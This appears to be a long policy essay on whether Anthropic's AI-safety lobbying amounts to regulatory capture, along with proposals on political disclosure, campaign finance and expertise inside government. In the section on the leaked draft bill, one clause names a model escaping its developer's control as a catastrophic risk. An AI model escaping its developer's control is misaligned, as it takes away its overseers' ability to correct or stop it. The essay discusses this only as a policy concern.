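Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rebutted the claims. Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because many of them are Anthropic's customers. The customer argument is weaker than it sounds, because a start-up that pays to use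 Claude is in a different position from one that trains a competing model.

The dispute resumed on November 30, 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. He also proposed limiting how quickly companies can use new models to build their successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Under the proposals, the government could also block a model's training or release. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) calls two of the proposals together "something close to a license to train".

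Sacks again called this regulatory capture. He wrote that the proposals would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. His reasoning matches the first column of the table, but Anthropic had already proposed a threshold in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* said its rules should cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A business that adapts a small model for its own use would fall far outside those rules.

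Sacks could reply that thresholds tend to fall. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. If legislators acted on those warnings by extending the same duties to small developers, Sacks's argument would be much stronger.

### Why Anthropic says it wants binding rules

Anthropic now wants the government to enforce safety standards before harm occurs, but its main objection to SB 1047 in 2024 was that the bill did this. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that accompanied the June proposal, explains the change. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws. He now thinks the dangers are clear, citing the fact that Anthropic's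 Claude Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in computer systems, and wants regulation modelled on aviation safety.

A sceptic can read the same dates differently. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead can tolerate more rules than one that is struggling to catch up. Karpf wants AI companies regulated and doesn't think they can be trusted to restrain themselves. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter post about the same article, he also objected that independent monitors achieve little unless the government can punish companies. Amodei's November proposals partly meet that objection, since they would give the government power to block a model.

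Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed, which is good evidence that he didn't invent the concern to protect its business. Commercial interests may still affect the details of Anthropic's proposals. He acknowledges that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices. That gives the company a reason to appear cautious, but attracting staff this way doesn't shut competitors out of the market.

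### The leaked bill

In October 2026 a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress became public. It would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the bill would have let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results, and would have overridden some state AI laws.

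Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. It seemed to him that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

A spokesperson said the bill represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legislative form. He also said the draft left out some policies Anthropic would like enacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft bill need not contain everything its author wants, but considers this one a very bad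 starting point. A company that wants a strict law has little reason to open negotiations with a weak one, though Anthropic may have thought nothing stronger could pass.

Anthropic soon said it would revise the bill, and its public position in November was tougher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. The company may have listened to its critics or wanted to repair its reputation. Either way, the critics could influence its position only because someone had leaked the draft. Circulating a bill privately is normal and legal in Washington, but it does poorly by the standard of open contest, just as it would if Andreessen Horowitz had done it.

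The draft also counts against Sacks's theory, because a company trying to burden its rivals with compliance costs would be unlikely to make the government's main power so difficult to use. The draft fits better with corrosive capture, the weakening of rules, because it would have replaced some state laws with a mild federal one. Sacks and Hashim both suspect Anthropic of self-interest, but they expect that self-interest to produce opposite kinds of law.

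### Who pays the safety advocates?

Yandle's theory also raises the question of whether anyone is paying the Baptists. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics worried that the fellows would lead officials to focus on speculative catastrophes and licensing rather than harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

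Open Philanthropy, the funder, also had ties to the companies that might benefit. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's leaders was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Horizon answered that it doesn't tell its fellows which policies to support and that they work for the offices that host them. Open Philanthropy has long said that it funds work on catastrophic risks because governments and other donors neglect them.

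Even if nobody instructs the fellows, their free help closely matches the subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe. But *Politico* reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through a scientific association. Anyone who objects to one programme should object to the other, or explain why the funders' different interests matter.

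Open Philanthropy published most of its grants, so outsiders could trace much of this money, unlike most of the election money that Public First Action has raised. The concentration of funding is a more serious problem, because when one couple supplies much of the money in a field, an advocacy group may avoid positions that would upset them, even if nobody asks it to.

The claim that the safety movement works for Anthropic is much less plausible. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes advocates who called themselves "viscerally angry" about the company's draft, which a front group would have defended. The backlash shows that prominent advocates will attack Anthropic when its proposals are weaker than they want, though it doesn't prove that every grantee is independent.

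### Separating motive from effect

If a company supports a rule to exclude its rivals, the rule should burden the company less than it burdens them. Comparing what each company would have to change is a way to check this. SB 53 made developers publish safety plans, which Anthropic already did, so it had little to change. By November 2026 Anthropic had also begun working with the kind of embedded evaluators that Amodei wants the law to require. Turning a company's existing practice into law may spread a good idea, but most of the burden falls on companies that don't already follow it.

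The proposed wait before using new models to build their successors would burden Anthropic more. The company had voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for the law. The rule might hurt the leading company most, since it has the best models to build with, but it could also protect that company by preventing a rival from suddenly catching up. The rule's effect on competition is hard to predict, so it is poor evidence of motive.

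It also matters whether the rule exempts rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The June thresholds support his claim, because they exempt most start-ups and cover Google and Meta, which can easily pay for audits. A new company that spends $1 billion on research before it has many customers would have to comply, but it could afford to. Developers of open models have a stronger complaint, because their extra burden comes from how they release models, not from their size.

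Support from independent experts is the best evidence that a rule has a public purpose. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the most advanced AI and estimated that only five to ten American companies were building it. It argued that a main task of regulation was to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Bengio and Hinton supported SB 1047 before legislators made the changes Anthropic wanted. These experts could be wrong, but a wish to protect Anthropic's sales can't explain their support.

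Some critics want stronger evidence of sincerity. In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), Jake Gold asked Amodei to back a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public, for anyone to run. Gold argued that this would slow the race and require real sacrifice from Anthropic. If Amodei agreed, it would be strong evidence that he wasn't protecting profits. But the law could still be a bad one even if it hurt Anthropic. Powerful models could never be recalled once released, so someone worried about biological weapons could sincerely refuse to support it.

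On this evidence, Anthropic's proposals would probably do little to keep out small competitors, though they could make it harder to release advanced open models. The company has a commercial interest in the details of the proposals. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the accuser has to show that a company supports regulation in order to exclude rivals, and nobody has shown this about Anthropic.

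### When "capture" is used against every rule

An accusation of regulatory capture can also serve a business interest. If people treat a large company's support for a rule as proof of capture, they should treat its opposition as evidence against capture. Andreessen Horowitz still warned that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups even though OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The firm may have been right, but an argument that counts against a rule whether or not the largest companies support it can't be used to identify which rules they have captured.

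Opponents of regulation can form their own coalition of bootleggers and Baptists. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, applied Yandle's theory to deregulation as well as regulation and found that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations. In the AI debate, people who sincerely worry about start-ups or competition with China can act as the Baptists, supplying the moral argument for investors who want lower costs. Sacks's background in venture capital and Amodei's job are both reasons to check their arguments.

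*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies instead of an approval system. This avoids giving an agency power that companies could capture. But courts usually award damages only after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the company's worth. Lawsuits also favour companies with large legal budgets. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and the case for both is strongest for harms that money can't repair.

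Other people who distrust the companies want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. People who share that worry can ask for public money to pay evaluators, or for a higher threshold if the costs fall on small firms. Someone who would still reject the rule with those changes is objecting to regulation itself. That position is legitimate, but the danger of capture supports it only if the capture would be strong in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

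## Rules that companies and governments could adopt

Most of the conduct that fails the six tests is legal, so stopping it would take either promises from the companies or new laws. A company can make a promise without waiting for Congress, but outsiders need a way to check whether the company has kept it. Laws are harder to escape, but the Supreme Court has ruled out several of the most direct ones.

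### What companies disclose now

The CPA-Zicklin Index is a common yardstick. The Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit, produces it each year with a research centre at the Wharton School. A company earns points by publishing what it gives to candidates, political committees, 501(c)(4) groups and trade associations, by stating a policy on political spending, and by having its directors review that spending. The index doesn't cover lobbying, and companies don't lose points for spending large sums, so a company could give $65 million to its own committees, as Meta did, and still score well.

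The lobbying recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, also covers indirect influence, such as paying for think tanks, research and public campaigns. The recommendation, revised in 2024, is mainly advice to governments, which don't have to follow it.

For years, Google, Meta and Microsoft have published lists of their political contributions and trade association memberships. These lists meet part of each standard. But a membership list doesn't show whether the company agreed with what an association asked for, and readers usually have to search public filings to find political donations that executives made with their own money.

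In its June 2026 statement, OpenAI said it had not given to super PACs or candidates and had no employee PAC. It promised to be transparent if that changed, and said groups that campaign on AI should be "honest about whom they represent". The statement did not mention trade associations or payments to nonprofits, such as OpenAI's pledge to the child safety coalition in California.

Anthropic itself announced its gifts to Public First Action, though it was slow to disclose the limits on the first. Its employees have also given $5.29 million as individuals, according to Transformer's election tracker. About $360,000 of that went to the company's own PAC in 384 contributions, and $3.15 million went to Public First in six contributions. A policy that covered only corporate and PAC money would therefore miss most of what Anthropic's employees gave to candidates and committees.

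The largest developers also publish safety frameworks that explain how they will test models for dangerous capabilities. The versions in force in 2025 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts or does research on its own. None treated the developer's own lobbying or election spending as a risk. Some frameworks have covered the influence a model might have on its users. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included models that could change people's beliefs, but the company dropped that category in 2025. Google added a category for harmful manipulation the same year.

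In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. A developer could apply the same idea to its staff, for example by promising not to use unreleased models to plan its political campaigns. The engineers who test models are poorly placed to judge lobbying, so this promise would fit better in a separate policy that the directors oversee.

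### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changed

Before its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also told them that it had backed political groups and expected to keep doing so.

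Securities law requires a company to disclose risks like these because they could affect the value of its shares. It does not require the company to list the groups it funds, its trade association dues or what its lobbyists ask for, and Congress has stopped regulators from writing a rule on political spending. Anthropic could probably leave out a $20 million gift as immaterial, because it is small relative to the company's finances. Its future annual reports may therefore disclose an investigation into the company without mentioning its next political donation.

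Shareholders who want more disclosure usually propose it at the annual meeting, and many companies have adopted policies under such pressure. This would be harder at Anthropic because a company that the founders control has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). A proposal the founders opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. The trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors could offer another route, because directors can adopt a disclosure policy without a shareholder vote.

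### A promise that outsiders could check

A useful commitment would be specific enough for someone outside the company to catch a breach. The table gives possible wording for four subjects.

| Promise | Who could check it | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| We will publish every payment over $10,000 to a political, advocacy or trade group, or to anyone who promotes our views, within 30 days, with any limits on its use | An outside auditor who can see the accounts | Paying through a consultant or an affiliate |
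| We will publish our position on each bill, and any draft text we give officials, within 14 days and before a vote | Legislators and their staff | Making the request by phone or through a trade association |
| Our senior executives will disclose personal gifts over $10,000 to groups that campaign on AI policy | An independent director, using signed yearly statements | Giving through a relative or a trust |
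| We will not demand a critic's donor list or messages to legislators unless an outside lawyer certifies that we need them and that no narrower request would do | The critic and the court | Leaving the legal action to an investor or ally |

The first promise would have revealed the limits on Anthropic's gift months earlier. It covers paid promoters because payments to them are hard to trace. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Dowdell reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Most of the posts did not mention any payment. Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, has a stake in the subject as one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, but it released the underlying data for others to check.

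A company could get around such a promise by donating through an affiliate. Perplexity holds government contracts, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Perplexity's $100,000 gift to Leading the Future came from a technically separate company, Perplex AI. The promise should therefore cover every business the company controls. An auditor would still struggle to find a favour that involved no payment.

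The second promise would have required Anthropic to publish its draft federal bill, which the public learned of from a leak. It would also help companies answer inaccurate criticism. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, wrote that Anthropic had publicly opposed SB 1047, but the company had offered to support the bill if legislators made certain changes. The main objection is that officials need frank technical advice, sometimes about weaknesses that criminals could exploit. A company could withhold those details and still publish what it wanted the law to say.

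Executives' personal donations are more sensitive because they involve individual political rights. California law forbids employers to control their employees' politics, so a company there couldn't ban donations. Asking a few senior executives to disclose large donations would be less restrictive, though the law might require that disclosure to be voluntary. Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future were already public, so disclosure would matter most for donations to dark money groups.

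Under the fourth promise, OpenAI could still have asked Encode whether Elon Musk funded it, but an outside lawyer would have had trouble certifying OpenAI's request for everything Encode had on SB 53. The promise could also commit the company to paying the nonprofits' legal fees, as Grimmelmann suggests, which would give the company a reason to keep its requests short.

These promises would mean little if a company could break them without consequences. Employees may be the best enforcers, since AI companies compete hard for them. OpenAI published its June statement shortly after staff pressed Chris Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting, as Transformer reported. A company may also fear that disclosing more than its rivals will expose it to attack. It could address this by signing now, with the promises taking effect once two competitors have signed too.

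### Stronger rules on donors and coordination

Campaign Legal Center, in its September 2026 report on the AI industry, proposed better disclosure of donors, rules that make outside spending truly independent of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. Disclosure has the best chance in court, because eight justices supported it in *Citizens United*.

The main disclosure bill is again the DISCLOSE Act. *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Whitehouse's office, notes that dark money spending was less than $5 million in 2006, a tiny fraction of the 2024 total. Earlier versions of the bill would have made groups that spend on elections name anyone who gave them $10,000 or more, even if the money went through another group first. Under those versions, Public First Action would have had to name the large donors whose money it passed to its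 super PACs.

The earlier versions also let a group withhold the names of donors who had told it in writing not to spend their money on campaigns, provided it kept that money separate. Anthropic's gifts came with that kind of restriction. A restricted gift can still free up other money for elections, so Congress should require groups that run campaigns to disclose large restricted gifts.

A law requiring every group that takes a position on a bill to disclose its donors would be legally risky. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state, because the rule covered far more groups than the state needed to investigate. A law limited to groups that spend heavily on elections would be safer, especially with an exception for donors who face threats.

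There is some evidence that disclosing donors changes how voters respond to political ads. In a 2015 experiment, the political scientists Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attack ads from unknown groups persuaded people more than ads from candidates did. Telling people about the groups' donors reduced that advantage.

Rules on coordination would have to cover consultants who work for both a candidate and a supportive super PAC, and candidates who help a super PAC raise money. Such rules would affect both sides of the AI debate. Transformer reports that a watchdog group was concerned about possible illegal coordination between Alex Bores's campaign and the super PAC Dream NYC because of their ties. Since *Buckley*, courts have let the government treat coordinated spending as a contribution and limit it. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on party spending makes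 that approach less secure, though it did not remove the limits on what outside donors give candidates.

New rules also need an agency that can enforce them. Democrats have proposed cutting the Federal Election Commission from six members to five so that it could no longer split evenly. Republicans object that the president's party could then use the commission against its opponents. That danger is real, but requiring at least one member of each party to support an investigation would bring back the deadlock.

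### Limits on corporate money

Campaign Legal Center's third proposal would require either a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, which needs approval from two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and 38 states. Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, has introduced an amendment that would let Congress and the states limit both contributions and spending.

Barrett has also proposed a rule that could be enacted without an amendment. *Barrett Introduces Two More Bills to Reform Campaign Finance*, from the representative's office, describes a bill that would require any PAC spending for or against a candidate to raise at least half its funds in the candidate's state. A national super PAC spending in three states couldn't raise half its money in each, so it would have to set up separate committees. Under this rule, Leading the Future, whose largest donors live in California,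 could hardly have spent money against Bores in New York. Courts would probably strike the rule down because it limits how much out-of-state money a group can spend.

Bauer (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, argues that courts have left Congress more room to regulate political spending by government contractors than other areas of campaign finance. Bauer, a former White House counsel, calls the existing ban on contractors' political spending a prohibition "largely in name only", partly because a company with contracts can still set up a PAC. He thinks a well-drafted reform would have a "reasonably good" chance of surviving Supreme Court review.

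The law partly supports his optimism, because the ban targets quid pro quo corruption, which Congress may still act against. In 2015 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the ban as it applied to individual contractors donating to candidates and parties. The court did not decide whether Congress could stop contractors from funding super PACs.

A stronger ban would also have to cover affiliates and executives. Connecticut bars executives of many state contractors from giving to candidates for state office, and a federal appeals court upheld that rule in 2010. If Congress could extend such a ban to super PAC donations, it would cover both Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, since their companies have won defence contracts. It might not cover Andreessen Horowitz, the largest donor, which invests in companies with contracts but need not hold any itself.

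Another bill would bar a company from spending on elections if one foreign investor owned 1 percent of it or several together owned 5 percent, according to Free Speech For People, a group that campaigns for such laws. Norway's sovereign wealth fund alone owns more than 1 percent of many large American companies, so the bill would in effect ban election spending by most of the stock market. That breadth makes it vulnerable in court. A federal judge blocked a Minnesota law with the same thresholds shortly before it was due to take effect in 2024.

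In 2024, Maine's voters approved by a large majority a $5,000 yearly limit on contributions to super PACs. The limit's supporters, who include Lawrence Lessig, hoped a legal challenge would lead the Supreme Court to reconsider whether such contributions can corrupt. A federal judge ruled against the limit in 2025, and its supporters appealed. Campaigners in Montana argue that because states create corporations and decide what powers they have, a state could decline to give them the power to spend on politics. Opponents would answer that a state can't use its corporate law to take away a constitutional right. Even if the Montana approach worked, wealthy individuals would still be free to spend.

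### Public money for candidates

Governments can also give candidates another source of money. New York City matches small donations to candidates for city office with up to eight dollars for each dollar given. Seattle sends residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates who accept limits on their fundraising. These programmes address Lessig's complaint about dependence on large donors.

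The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen found in 2022 that Seattle's vouchers more than tripled the number of donors in city council races and attracted many more candidates. But the vouchers did not keep corporate money out. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's committee for the council elections, and most of the candidates the committee backed lost.

Public funding would help a candidate less against a super PAC with far more money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that a state may not give a candidate extra public money because an opponent or outside group has spent more. A congressional candidate with $1 million in matching funds would get nothing extra if a network spent $8 million on attack ads. The candidate could at least pay for a reply, which would matter most to a legislator who lacked rich allies like those Bores had.

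### Expertise inside government

Changing election rules would not reduce officials' reliance on AI developers for information such as what a safety test costs. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* says this gap in knowledge makes capture more likely, especially when a few companies build the most advanced models. The researchers who interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 recommended that governments hire and train more technical staff, pay for independent research, and give people outside industry a say before officials draft a bill.

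Technical staff can bring industry's views with them. One of the 17 experts thought that more technical knowledge in congressional offices sometimes made extreme regulation less likely, which could be an improvement or a form of cultural capture. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that officials already defer too much to technologists. Mercatus is right that engineers have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. But an agency without engineers must rely on the companies' engineers for facts, so it makes more sense to hire technical staff alongside economists, lawyers and people who know the affected workplaces.

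Independent research needs money and computing power. A university lab that depends on an AI developer for both may avoid questions that could embarrass the developer. A government can offer grants and access to computers without choosing what researchers conclude. But governments also have interests, and can cut off researchers whose findings they dislike. Funding from several public and private sources is therefore safer than funding from any one.

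Birhane and colleagues also want people who take part in regulation, or who publish research on AI's effects on society, to declare conflicts of interest. They list their own funders, which include the MacArthur Foundation and part of the Omidyar Group. They take other lessons from the tobacco industry, including binding rules for meetings between companies and officials. The comparison is limited because AI regulators need information that only developers have, while health officials can write good tobacco policy without much help from cigarette makers. Officials could still meet with companies, take notes, and publish who attended and what they discussed.

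Most of the 17 experts doubted that transparency alone would restrain companies. One thought reporting lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Even so, such reports would fill a large gap in federal disclosure, and researchers could use them to test whether policy changed after the meetings.

Limits on moving between government and industry involve a harder trade-off between preventing favoritism and letting firms hire people with expertise. Mirko Draca and two other economists found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their income when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for connections as well as knowledge. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them. But Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that financial firms took less risk after hiring former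 regulators, as one would expect if the firms wanted the regulators' expertise.

A long ban on working for AI companies could stop some officials from doing favours for future employers, but it could also discourage good engineers from joining the government. A narrower rule would bar former officials from lobbying their old agency for two years while letting them do technical work. Former officials can evade such a rule by giving advice behind the scenes, so it should also cover paid advice on lobbying. The 2024 interviews also suggest that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest.

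### Do limits protect incumbents?

Bradley Smith objects that limits on political money protect incumbents, and his objection applies to several of these proposals. Incumbents also write most of the rules, and a legislator who fears a super PAC has a personal reason to vote for limits on super PACs.

Two studies suggest that campaign finance rules don't always help incumbents. Eric Avis and three other economists studied a Brazilian reform that capped spending in mayoral elections at different levels in different towns. Stricter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy, and reduced the share of mayors who won re-election. Griffith and Noonen found that incumbents also did worse under Seattle's vouchers. However, American courts wouldn't allow Brazil's caps, and local elections differ from races for Congress.

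The Brazilian study also found no significant short-term improvement in education or health policy, so rules on money can change who runs and who wins without quickly changing what governments do. The objection is stronger against complicated rules, which incumbents with experienced lawyers can follow more easily than newcomers can, and against enforcement by officials who owe their jobs to one party. Ballot measures can reduce politicians' conflict of interest in writing the rules. Voters adopted both Seattle's vouchers and Maine's limit on super PACs this way.
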